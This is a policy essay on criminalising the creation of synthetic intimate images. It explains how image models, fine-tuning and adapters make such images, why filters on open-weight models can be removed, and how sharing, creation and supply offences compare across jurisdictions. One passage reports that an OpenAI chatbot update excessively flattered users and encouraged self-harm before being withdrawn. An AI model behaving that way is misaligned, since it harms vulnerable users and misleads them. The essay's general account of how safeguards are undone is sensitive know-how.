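# What outlawing the creation of synthetic intimate images demands of image models

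## How image models make intimate images, and what a law can forbid

A synthetic intimate image is a realistic image, made or altered by software, that appears to show a real person nude or in a sexual or similarly private state. Making one used to take some skill with photo-editing software. Generative image models have removed most of that work, and a nudification tool (software or a service that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image) removes the rest. Legislatures first targeted people who spread such images. Several have since made it a crime to create one without consent, even if nobody else ever sees it, and since 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union have also placed duties on those who make and supply the tools. But many image models run on private computers, where no company or regulator can monitor them. How the models work strongly affects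 what these laws can achieve there and what they require of a model's developer.

### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward and a reverse process. The forward process needs no learning. A computer adds random noise to a photograph, a little at a time, until only static remains. A neural network has to learn the reverse process. It is trained on an enormous number of photographs at every level of noise, each time estimating what the noise has covered up. Once it does this well, it can start from pure static with no photograph beneath it and remove the noise step by step, with rough structure appearing before fine detail.

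For flow matching, a widely used variant, *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) gives the corrupted picture as z = (1 − σ)z₀ + σε, where z₀ is the clean picture, ε is random noise and σ runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network receives z and predicts ε − z₀, the direction from picture to noise. Generation starts at σ = 1 and takes small steps in the opposite direction. In most systems z₀ is a compressed code for the picture, and a decoder expands the finished code into pixels.

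During training, the network receives each noisy picture with its caption and learns which corrections go with which words. At generation time, the user's request takes the caption's place, and an added guidance term steers every step towards that request.

A photograph can steer the process too. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to a picture that the user supplies and then denoises the result, which keeps the general arrangement while the model generates new detail. Newer editing models take the photograph as a direct input. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), at the image-model company Black Forest Labs, trained a network on millions of linked pictures and instructions so that it uses the reference photograph and the text together. In one demonstration, the network takes a woman from a single photograph, moves her to a street in Freiburg and then makes it snow. She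 remains recognisably the same person throughout, even though the network had no further training on her appearance.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with that file and ordinary software can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run privately and alter.

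Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) used only three to five snapshots of a subject, such as a particular dog, to tie that subject to a new word in the model's vocabulary. The model could then show the same dog at the Acropolis, in a bucket or getting a haircut, none of which the snapshots contained. It had already learned what dogs, buckets and haircuts look like in its original training, so the snapshots only had to supply what was distinctive about this dog. The paper tested objects and pets, but the principle is not limited to them.

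Full fine-tuning produces a second copy of the whole model, while an adapter stores only a small set of changes to it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most common kind of adapter. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, and LoRA freezes these and trains a small correction to each table, written as the product of two thin tables. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 holds a million numbers, but two thin tables of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 hold only 8,000 in total. On a large language model, this cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and users could swap these files while the model stayed loaded. For image models, a comparison in *DiffFit* (2023) found that full fine-tuning required storing 859 million numbers for each subject, while an adapter required less than one per cent of that and gave results that looked about equally good. The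 small size matters to a regulator because one person can train an adapter and thousands can then download it in seconds, each adding to an ordinary model something its developer never put there.

### Combining what the model never saw together

An image model trained on no fake nudes may still be able to make them, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on child protection, tested this ability with harmless concepts. They trained diffusion models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture that showed both. Above a certain amount of training data, the models still drew blonde people in glasses.

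Simpler experiments give some idea of when this works. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small, giving eight combinations. Examples of four were enough to teach the model to change shape, colour and size independently, and so to draw the other four. The ability arrived suddenly. Their explanation is that the success rates for the three properties multiply, because a picture is right only if all three are, so steady progress on each property can produce a sudden rise in correct pictures. A model that gets each property right half the time succeeds on one attempt in eight, while one that gets each right nine times in ten succeeds on nearly three in four.

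Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* that the variety of training images matters more than their number. They kept the number of images at about 15,000 and varied how many colours each shape appeared in. The models drew roughly 40 per cent of the unseen pairs correctly when trained on two colours per shape, and all of them when trained on six or more. But models that had to combine a shape with a number of objects mostly produced touching blobs, even after seeing three quarters of the combinations. Combining familiar features is also different from extending them beyond the range seen in training. A model trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels coped with a radius of 24 but failed from 27.

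Researchers only partly understand why recombination works. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, traces one form of it to locality, meaning that the correction the network makes at each spot depends on nearby pixels and on only a few of the user's conditions. Among the models tested, only those with this property could draw more objects than any training picture had contained, and imposing it on a model that lacked it gave that model the same ability.

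Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results on coloured circles directly to large commercial models. They also show a big public model failing at a combination that looks easy. When prompted for a panda in an unusual colour, it tinted the background instead. Faces and bodies are still close to the favourable case, because a general-purpose model is trained on a great many faces on a great many bodies, in all sorts of dress. If its training pictures included nudes, a particular face on an unclothed body is an unfamiliar pairing of familiar things. The face can come from the training data, from fine-tuning or from one reference photograph. A model trained on no nudes would be nearer to the one prompted for a circle outside its range, and this is the hope behind keeping such pictures out of the training data.

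### A hosted service and a private computer

A hosted image model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can inspect every request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document from April 2026, describes checks that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, and a separate monitoring model that examines any uploaded picture and then the finished image before the user sees it. The version released that September builds on the same safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Users may try to word requests to get past these checks, but they cannot switch them off. The provider can also close an account, fix a fault quickly or take the model offline.

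The developer loses all of that control when the model runs on the user's own machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters "trivial" to disable for someone who holds the weights, and they point out that no one can centrally monitor use. Nor can anyone recall the model. They give the example of OpenAI, which updated its hosted chatbot in April 2025 and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer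 Z.AI, note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

The same features are why people want open weights. Tse and colleagues list research that needs direct access to the weights, use without an internet connection, and work on sensitive data that must stay on site. They also argue that the largest open models demand so much computing power and expertise that misuse is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. That limit does not apply to image models. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a recent open-weight release that generates and edits pictures on consumer graphics cards.

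### Where a safeguard can sit

There are four main places to put an obstacle, and they fare very differently once someone has downloaded the weights.

| Place | What happens there | After the download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out certain images before training | The gap remains, though fine-tuning may fill it |
| Weights | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, or alters it so that it no longer produces a chosen subject | The change travels with the file, and so does the user's power to undo it |
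| Surrounding software | Filters check the request or the finished image | The user can remove them |
| Hosting sites | The site takes down models and adapters adapted for abuse | New users have a harder search; existing copies keep working |

Labels that mark a picture as synthetic have the same weakness as the surrounding software. Tse and colleagues note that a private user can run a model without the labels, and can remove even those that a developer has built into the weights.

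So after release, a developer has only the training data and the weights to rely on, and neither can fully prevent misuse. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data; the realistic aim is to make that onerous. Black Forest Labs (2026), which publishes open-weight image models, reports that extra training before release cut its models' vulnerabilities to serious misuse, including synthetic intimate images, by 77 to 98 per cent. These figures are the company's own and cover the period before release, so they don't account for later fine-tuning by determined users.

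Most people get their models and adapters from somebody else, so the sites that host them matter even though they make nothing themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes removal by these sites among the available measures, under terms of service that prohibit models modified for harmful purposes. It also mentions staged release, in which a developer first gives a model to outside auditors or a small group. After wider release, the developer can no longer easily reverse the decision.

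### Sharing, creating, supplying

A law can forbid any of three acts. A sharing offence punishes sending or publishing a synthetic intimate image, or threatening to publish it. A creation offence punishes making one without consent, whether or not anyone else sees it. A supply offence punishes making, adapting or providing a tool for creating such images, and the British and European duties of 2026 are of this type. Sharing offences are the most common. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, finds them in a range of countries and creation offences in a smaller but growing number. In England and Wales, a person who made a fake of an adult and kept it private committed no crime until recently, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI-generated sexual deepfakes*.

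Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model, makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own computer and shows nobody. He commits no sharing offence unless he sends the picture to someone or threatens to publish it. Under a creation offence he is guilty as soon as the picture exists, but his colleague does not know about it, no provider has a record of the request, and the only evidence is on his disk. The police will probably find it only if they search the computer for some other reason or if someone sees his screen. A supply offence does not cover his conduct but, depending on its wording, may apply to the developer who released the weights, whoever fine-tuned them for this purpose, or the site that offered the adapter. It can prevent his picture only if one of them acted before he downloaded the files. If he had used a hosted service instead, a filter might have refused the request, and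 the provider could have kept a record of it.

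## The case for punishing sharing and leaving private creation alone

Some people think the criminal law should punish a man who makes a fake nude of his colleague only if he shares the picture or threatens to, even if he behaved badly by making it. They argue that the gravest harm comes when other people see the picture and perhaps believe it, and that an image nobody else sees is more like a private fantasy or a sketch in a locked drawer. They add that the police could find such images only by searching private devices, and that a law the police can seldom enforce would lead victims to expect protection they will not get. England and Wales took this approach until Parliament passed a creation offence in 2025. American federal law and the European Union's minimum standard still take it for images of adults.

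### The Law Commission's reasons

The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends law reform to the government, made the best-known official case for punishing sharing but not private creation. When its review began in 2019, sharing a private sexual image to cause distress was a crime, but the offence did not cover ordinary pictures altered to make them sexual. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) proposed a base offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. It also proposed more serious offences for acting for sexual gratification, intending to humiliate or distress, or threatening to share. According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, it should not matter for sharing and threats whether the image is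 original, altered or wholly created.

The Commission advised against making it an offence to create such an image. In a passage that the criminal lawyer Danielle Reece-Greenhalgh quotes in *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, the Commission wrote that such an offence "would be difficult to enforce" and that a sharing offence could capture "the most harmful consequences of this behaviour". It acknowledged that its advice might disappoint victims.

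*Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022), a critical commentary, describes the rest of the Commission's reasoning. The Commission accepted that making the image violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but thought the harm too slight for the criminal law. It reasoned that the serious harm arises when the image is shared, and that a subject who doesn't know about the image suffers little or no harm. It concluded that an offence would therefore interfere disproportionately with the maker's freedom of expression.

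The Commission treated secret photography differently. Under its scheme, a man who photographs a colleague undressing commits an offence even if he shows nobody and she never finds out. The Commission held that taking an image violates privacy in a more tangible way than making one, whether or not the subject knows. A photograph records real details of her body that she had kept private, while an image model makes those details up.

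That distinction matters because the enforcement problem applies to hidden photographs too. The Commission even proposed an offence of installing equipment to take such images, while noting that investigators cannot always tell whether the equipment recorded anything. So difficulty of proof was not enough on its own to rule out an offence, and it counted against a making offence because the Commission had also judged the harm to be low.

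Allen argues that the Commission was inconsistent. It recommended elsewhere that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm in intimate image cases, since such harm is subjective and hard to establish. If the wrong lies in the act, she argues, a supposed lack of harm cannot excuse making the images. But a legislature can ban a kind of conduct because it usually does serious harm, without requiring prosecutors to prove harm in each case. The Commission thought that sharing usually does serious harm and that private making usually does not, and the better objection is that it was wrong about private making.

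The government accepted the Commission's recommendations, and the Online Safety Act 2023 created the offences of sharing and threatening to share.

### Detection and proof

While the creation offence was still a bill, Reece-Greenhalgh pointed out that finding a private image doesn't prove that the suspect made it. He may say that somebody sent it to him unasked, and the police then have to reconstruct the file's history from his devices to show that he created it. She expected fewer charges than campaigners hoped for, and thought many of the people caught would be adolescent boys experimenting with software, who might need education more than prison.

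To find many more of these images, the police would have to search many more devices, or somebody would have to install scanning software on them. A creation offence does not by itself authorise either. Its supporters have to choose between ordinary search rules, under which the police will catch few makers, and looser rules that intrude on many people who have made no such images. Allen accepts the first option, arguing that the offence would give victims a choice they now lack and set a public standard even if prosecutions were few. The value of this depends partly on how many people obey a law they could safely break, which cannot be worked out from the number of charges.

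A sharing offence largely avoids this difficulty because a shared picture has a recipient, and sending it usually leaves a message and an account. It also makes no difference whether the picture came from a hosted service or from an open-weight model on a private computer, which is a considerable advantage for a legislature worried about models it cannot monitor.

### Publication and removal in American law

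The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a real or synthetic intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, or to threaten to do so. Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison. AlgeriaTech's *A Unanimous Senate Vote* gives a maximum of 18 months for threatening to publish a synthetic image of an adult, and higher maximums when the subject is a minor. It also says the Act covers creation, but the offences Bailie lists begin with publication and threats.

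The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's notice and, in words quoted by the law firm C.A. Goldberg, to "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". All fifty states have criminal laws on distributing intimate images without consent, and a few also punish creating them. Bailie reports that Texas punishes unlawful production with up to a year in prison, and that Florida punishes wilfully generating an altered sexual image of an identifiable person with up to five years.

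Congress may yet add a civil claim that covers creation. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue over synthetic intimate images, and PolicySoup's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* lists production as a ground separate from disclosure. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House never voted on it, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Bill Allowing Victims to Sue Over Deepfake Porn Videos*. The Senate passed the bill again, by unanimous consent, on 13 January 2026. It had not become law by the middle of the year, when WTFVote's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* showed it held at the House's desk and the House's own version was in committee. A civil claim would not depend on the police detecting the image, but the victim would still have to learn that it exists.

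### Private possession and the First Amendment

American defenders of private creation can also appeal to the Constitution. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a narrow legal category of material that appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A state may therefore ban its sale. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), after officers had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish him merely for possessing them there. It reasoned that government has no business telling a man what to read or watch in his own home.

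The Court limited that rule in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which let states ban the possession of sexual images of actual children even at home. The Court distinguished Ohio's aim of protecting the children in the pictures from Georgia's aim of protecting the viewer's mind. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on realistic sexual images of children made without any real child, reasoning that the ban covered images that were not obscene and did not record the abuse of any victim.

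The latest test is a criminal case in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children and with sending them to a minor, but conceded that the images showed no actual child. Judge Lee (2026) held for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* on 25 August 2026 that the possession charge was unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg, because *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled. The government had argued that such images help abusers groom children, may normalise abuse, sustain a market for real material and make real victims harder to identify. The court answered that the Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002, and that changes in technology did not entitle a lower court to overrule it.

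The ruling is narrow because the appeal concerned only possession. The production, distribution and transfer charges remain. Judge Lee wrote a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. In November, Calvert (2026) also argued that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute.

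These cases support private creation of synthetic intimate images less than they first appear to. *Free Speech Coalition* protected pictures that showed no real person, whereas a synthetic intimate image appears to show one. A footnote in the opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) addresses this difference. In 2002 the Supreme Court treated innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual as a separate category. It wrote that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and left their status undecided. An adult's interests may weigh less, but a state could still argue that its law protects the person in the picture, as Ohio's protected children, and does not try to control what the viewer thinks.

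*Stanley* is more helpful to the man with the laptop, but it concerns possession and he would be charged with creation. That distinction matters in law, even if it seems thin when he makes and keeps the picture on the same machine. His picture might also fall outside the obscenity cases, since a plain nude may show no sexual conduct. Prosecutors would then have to justify the ban by the harm to the woman it depicts, rather than by treating the picture as unprotected obscenity.

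### The European minimum

Directive 2024/1385, the European Union's law on violence against women and domestic violence, sets a minimum standard that every member state's criminal law must meet by 14 June 2027. Its offences include "the non-consensual sharing of intimate or manipulated material" (Council of the European Union, 2024). Bailie notes that the standard also covers threats.

The EU Directive does not cover an image that stays private, because it requires publication. The European Commission's original proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)105*, also covered producing or manipulating an image only if the person then made it accessible to a multitude of users. Plataforma Mulheres (2026), a Portuguese women's rights organisation, criticises the Directive for punishing sharing only when the image becomes "public". The organisation reads recital 25 as excluding closed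 groups, private chats and accounts that require a subscription.

That minimum therefore covers less than the British sharing offence. If the man sends the picture to one friend, he commits a crime in England, but the Directive does not require member states to punish him. National parliaments may go further. The Netherlands punishes making or possessing a sexual image of someone without their knowledge or consent with up to a year in prison.

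### Four hard cases

Suppose the colleague borrows the man's laptop and finds the picture. The argument that she suffers little harm no longer applies, because it assumed that she did not know about the picture. Reece-Greenhalgh writes that people who discover such images of themselves report a violation of their bodily integrity, often likening it to a sexual contact offence. Searches are also less of a worry, because the police have a complainant and only one device to examine. Yet the man has committed no crime under a law that punishes only sharing. The Commission recommended that showing an image to another person should count as sharing, as barnoldlaw's *Sexting* (2022) records, but the man showed it to nobody.

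Defenders can fairly reply that guilt should not depend on who happens to open a laptop. But that also gives a legislature a reason to punish every maker, since any of these files might be found. Allen similarly argues that makers should answer for the risk of hacking and leaks because they created it. Of the four cases, this one weakens the view most.

An image kept for a later threat is a smaller problem for the case against punishing private creation, because the threat itself can be an offence. Say a man makes a picture in March and uses it in September to demand money. The Commission wanted the threat offence to cover implicit and conditional threats, and threats to share an image that does not exist. The British law of 2023 also applies whether or not the image exists, so the victim need not prove that the man has it. Until September, though, he has committed no offence. A legislature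 could narrow this gap by punishing possession with a harmful purpose, as Florida does when someone possesses an altered sexual image and intends to promote it maliciously. But prosecutors would struggle to prove that purpose before he had told anyone about it.

Drawing is a better example for defenders of private creation. Few people would prosecute a man for sketching his colleague nude from imagination and putting the sketch in a drawer. Allen says that a deepfake takes a level of involvement beyond simple fantasy, but a careful sketch takes far more involvement than giving a photograph to a nudification tool. Realism is a better way to distinguish the two, because anyone who finds the sketch knows it is a drawing, while a synthetic image may pass for a photograph. British law makes this distinction in its sharing offence, which covers photographs, film and images that appear to be either.

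Realism does this damage through what other people believe when they see the picture. If that is the reason to forbid creation, the wrong still lies in the risk of exposure, as defenders argued. To condemn an image that is certain to stay hidden, critics need a separate argument that creation itself wrongs the person.

Drawings can also be unlawful. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a man's conviction for receiving obscene drawn images of fictional minors. According to CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. *Stanley* does not establish a right to receive obscene material from others.

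A written story is even less like a photograph. If the man describes his colleague in a sexual scene in his diary, nobody could mistake the page for a record of her body. The intimate image offences would not cover the story even if he published it, although other laws might. Defenders of sharing offences therefore treat a realistic picture as worse than words once other people see it, and deny only that the difference matters before then. That position is consistent, but it depends on the picture staying private, and a file on an internet-connected computer is easier to steal or send by mistake than a diary in a drawer.

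### What the view asks of image models

Punishing sharing but not private creation would require almost nothing of image models. The Law Commission's terms of reference limited it to individual offenders and excluded platforms. The Take It Down Act places a duty on companies, but only on platforms where people publish images, and only after a victim sends notice. A developer could release an open-weight model with no filters, no refusal training and nudes throughout its training data without breaching either the Act's publication offence or its removal rule.

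Punishing only sharing appeals to people who value open models, partly because researchers and artists keep full use of the weights and the law places responsibility on the person who chose to expose somebody. The burden falls on the victim and the platforms. She has to find and report each picture, and the platforms have to look only for identical copies. Anyone who still has the model can generate a different picture of her, and she would have to send another notice.

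## The case for punishing the person who creates the image

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, argues that a man who makes a fake nude of his colleague wrongs her as soon as the picture exists, even if nobody else sees it. *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) makes this argument in support of a bill by Baroness Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords. Within months, Owen and her allies persuaded the government to change its own proposals, and England and Wales now have a creation offence.

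### Autonomy and the standing threat

McGlynn argues from principle that making the picture violates the woman's sexual autonomy, dignity and privacy. The maker decides how she looks and what she does in a sexual scene she never agreed to. McGlynn compares this to voyeurism, which most countries punish even if the victim never finds out. In *The ‘new voyeurism’*, McGlynn and Toparlak develop the comparison and urge legislators to criminalise the creation of these images.

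Secretly filming a woman wrongs her even if she never finds out, so her not knowing about a synthetic image is no reason to leave its private creation unpunished. The comparison with secret filming is weaker against the Law Commission's point that a hidden camera records real facts about her body, while an image model invents them. McGlynn replies that victims experience the fakes as real. One woman said that looking at the ordinary photographs used to make them had come to feel "like the picture of an assault". But that testimony comes from women who found out. For a woman who never does, the case for punishment depends on the principle that other people need her consent before they make realistic sexual images of her. Surveys of victims can't settle whether the criminal law should enforce that principle.

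A second argument is that the person who creates the image could later share it. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*, Owen described a woman who learns that her partner has made a sexual fake of her. He has not threatened to share it, but she knows that he can. Owen called this "a very real threat" and wanted prison to be an available sentence. McGlynn, like Allen, adds that the image could be hacked or released by accident. This argument doesn't require proof that the image was ever released, because legislatures often punish people for creating a risk, as they do with drunk drivers who reach home safely.

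McGlynn argues that deepfaking also harms women who have not been targeted, because fear of it drives them away from public life online. She cites a 2024 survey of women in which 91 per cent called deepfaking a threat to women's safety. This harm is a reason to want fewer synthetic intimate images, but the survey cannot show that a creation offence would reduce their number.

### Fantasy, free expression and overreach

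Lara Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University in Canada, questions the new criminal laws and the habit of equating deepfake pornography with misogyny and sexual harm. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting deepfakes* (2023) treats some of this material as sexual fantasy, and warns that an ever wider idea of sex crime marginalises people with unusual sexual tastes and exposes racialised and marginalised men to surveillance and prosecution.

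McGlynn answers that a fantasy stays in the head, while a digital file can get out. She distinguishes a drawing from a digital file on the same ground. This is a good answer, but it relies on the risk of release rather than the principle of autonomy. If sexual use of a woman's likeness without her consent were enough for a crime, making a sketch and keeping it in a locked drawer would be a crime too. The most defensible version of her case holds that the image is wrong because the woman did not consent, and that the wrong is serious enough to punish because the image is realistic and easy to copy.

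She points out that the right to free expression is not absolute and that the images use a woman's personal data without her consent. She also argues that the abuse silences women, so free speech is a reason for the ban as well as against it. This argument is more persuasive for pictures that circulate than for a single file that nobody else has seen.

McGlynn responds to fears of too many prosecutions by arguing that the police will become involved only when somebody learns of the image, and that existing guidance steers cases involving young people towards education and warnings. Much like Allen, she thinks a prohibition has symbolic value even if prosecutions are few. But she also writes in *Deepfake porn* (2024), published by Durham University, that criminal justice is not the only or even the primary solution to sexual violence.

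Her evidence for deterrence is mixed. In a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American campaign group, most of those who admitted to image-based abuse said that criminal penalties would have been the best deterrent. They were guessing about their own past behaviour, and most people could not yet generate synthetic intimate images. Stronger evidence came after the British government announced a creation offence in April 2024. A nudification tool and the largest website for sexual deepfakes both blocked visitors from the United Kingdom before Parliament had passed anything. But a man running a downloaded model at home has much less reason than these businesses to think that anyone will notice him.

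### How the motive requirement disappeared

The April 2024 proposal already covered people who did not intend to share the image. According to The Star's *UK to criminalise the creation of intimate deepfake images* (2024), they would have faced an unlimited fine. But prosecutors would have had to prove a motive, such as sexual gratification or a wish to cause distress.

McGlynn objected that a motive requirement discourages the police from pursuing a case before a prosecutor sees it, as had happened with an earlier offence of sharing sexual images. A maker might say that he was joking or trying out new software, and investigators would have to disprove it. She wanted the offence to depend on consent alone. The 2024 bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election that summer, and Owen then introduced her own bill.

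The new government eventually put its creation offence into the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before the Lords. At the bill's third reading in early 2025, the justice minister Lord Ponsonby moved an amendment with no motive requirement, telling the House that making such an image should be a criminal violation of privacy "whatever the perpetrator's purpose". The amendment also covered more kinds of image than the government had first proposed.

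Two disputes remained. Owen wanted to punish people who ask others to make the images, and Ponsonby gave way during the debate. The government still wanted a fine to be the only penalty. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a former judge, said a fine would not deter the very rich or people who couldn't pay it. Ponsonby replied that prosecutors would probably also charge threats to share or other offences that carry prison. But those offences don't cover a man who has made a picture and done nothing else, which is the only situation that needs a creation offence. The final Act allows prison sentences.

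### Section 138 in detail

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force on 6 February 2026. It adds two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, one for creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult and one for requesting it.

To prove creation, prosecutors must show that the defendant intentionally made the image, that the person in it did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she consented. The court considers all the circumstances, including anything he did to find out whether she consented. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. Other offences cover images of children. Ponsonby explained that an intimate state includes sexual acts, intimate parts that are exposed or covered only by underwear, and using a toilet.

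The Act excludes some edits. If the colleague once sent the man a real nude photograph and he brightens it or crops the background, he has not created a purported intimate image, because the result shows nothing intimate that the original did not. The exclusion no longer applies if he removes clothing or adds another person to the scene.

A defendant escapes conviction if he proves on the balance of probabilities that he had a reasonable excuse. Ponsonby said the defence was for exceptional circumstances, which nobody could list in advance while the technology kept changing. The opposition wanted to remove it. Safety testers who check whether a model will produce fakes of real people may need it, though they would be wiser to use volunteers who have consented. The government must review this defence and the equivalent one for requests, and report within two years of the Act's coming into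 force, by early February 2028. The Act does not require a review of whether the offences reduce abuse.

The requesting offence applies even if nobody makes the image, and wherever in the world the person asked is. A request can be a public post, a private message or the acceptance of somebody's offer. The offence can therefore cover a man who can't run a model himself and pays a stranger abroad to do it. Its wording refers to requests made to persons, so it fits a prompt typed into software less well. If the prompt succeeds, the user has probably created the image. If a filter blocks it, there is no image, and English law does not generally punish attempts at offences that only a magistrates' court can try.

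Both offences are of that minor kind. The maximum sentence is currently six months in prison, a fine, or both. A court can also take away the image and anything containing it, so the man could lose his laptop. Prosecutors ordinarily have six months from the date of a minor offence to bring a charge. For these offences they have three years, but they must also act within six months of having enough evidence. If the colleague first finds the picture four years after the man made it, prosecutors can no longer charge him with creating it.

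### Creation offences elsewhere

Several legislatures have chosen longer sentences, while others punish creation only as part of something else. The table uses Bailie's comparison from August 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Is private creation a crime? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | 6 months |
| South Korea | Yes | 7 years |
| Victoria | Yes | 3 years |
| New South Wales | Yes | 3 years |
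| South Australia | Yes | 2 years |
| Australia, federal law | No; creation aggravates the offence of transmission | 7 years instead of 6 |
| Scotland | No, but the government has proposed it | Not applicable |
| Northern Ireland | No, but the government has proposed it | Not applicable |

South Korea also punishes possessing, buying, saving or watching sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. With a possession offence, investigators don't have to prove that the suspect made the file. But the offence also covers people who only received or watched the file, and the police still need a reason to search the computer.

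Victoria's law dates from 2022, before image models were in wide use. Its example is a person who digitally puts somebody's face onto a naked body from an online magazine. The offence applies equally to a person who uses an image model, because it is defined by the resulting image, whatever the technique.

Under Australian federal law, someone who creates a sexual deepfake but never shares it commits no deepfake offence, because the offence requires transmission. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that a court passed the first sentence under that law in October 2026. The defendant had both created and distributed the images. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) records that he received two years and three months but avoided immediate imprisonment. Dutch courts first applied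 the country's image-abuse law to a sexual deepfake in November 2023, and McGlynn reports a sentence of 180 hours of community service. That defendant had also distributed what he made, so neither case shows how a court would treat private creation alone.

Scots law punishes disclosing an intimate image or threatening to disclose it, but not creating or commissioning one. Scottish Legal News' *Law Society backs ‘future-proofed’ law against deepfake pornography* reports that the Law Society of Scotland has told a Scottish Parliament inquiry that it supports the government's proposed offence of creating such images. The Society wants wording that does not depend on any particular technology. Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to amend a bill already before the Assembly to make it an offence to create, request, share or threaten to share such images.

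### How a private image comes to light

Cases are easiest to investigate when the maker involves somebody else. McGlynn describes what happened to Jodie, a campaigner who uses a pseudonym. A man posted her pictures and details on a forum, where others used them to make a sexual deepfake. A request like that leaves a post and potential witnesses, and the requesting offence lets the police act on it even if they never find the person who ran the software.

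Sometimes an image comes to light because of another crime. In a British case described in Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026), a man stalked a woman using fake accounts, AI-generated intimate images and threatening packages. She suspected a former partner and confided in a childhood friend, but DNA evidence showed that the friend was responsible. He had sent her plenty of material that could serve as evidence, which someone who only creates images does not do.

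A hosted service's records help only if the police can get them. *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that British police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases involving Grok, the image-generating chatbot on the social network X, even though the victims could see the images. Victims said that requests to X had gone unanswered, and some suspects were anonymous or overseas.

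An image kept on a private computer usually comes to light only by accident or during a search for something else. Police cannot ordinarily get a warrant to look for it under the general power in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, because that power covers offences that can go before a jury and the creation offence cannot. If they suspect only that a man has made and kept a fake nude, they would need his agreement, another legal power or evidence of a more serious crime. A colleague who finds the image on his laptop can give a witness statement, but the man may have wiped the disk before the police have any right to take it.

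### Charging figures

The available British charging figures are discouraging and mostly concern sharing and threats. On 7 October 2026 the campaign group #NotYourPorn, with the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day, submitted a super-complaint, a formal complaint about systemic failings in policing. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* gives a charging rate of 4.5 per cent for image-based abuse across 39 police forces in 2025, with some forces below 1 per cent. Home Office data showed 569 charges in 2025/26.

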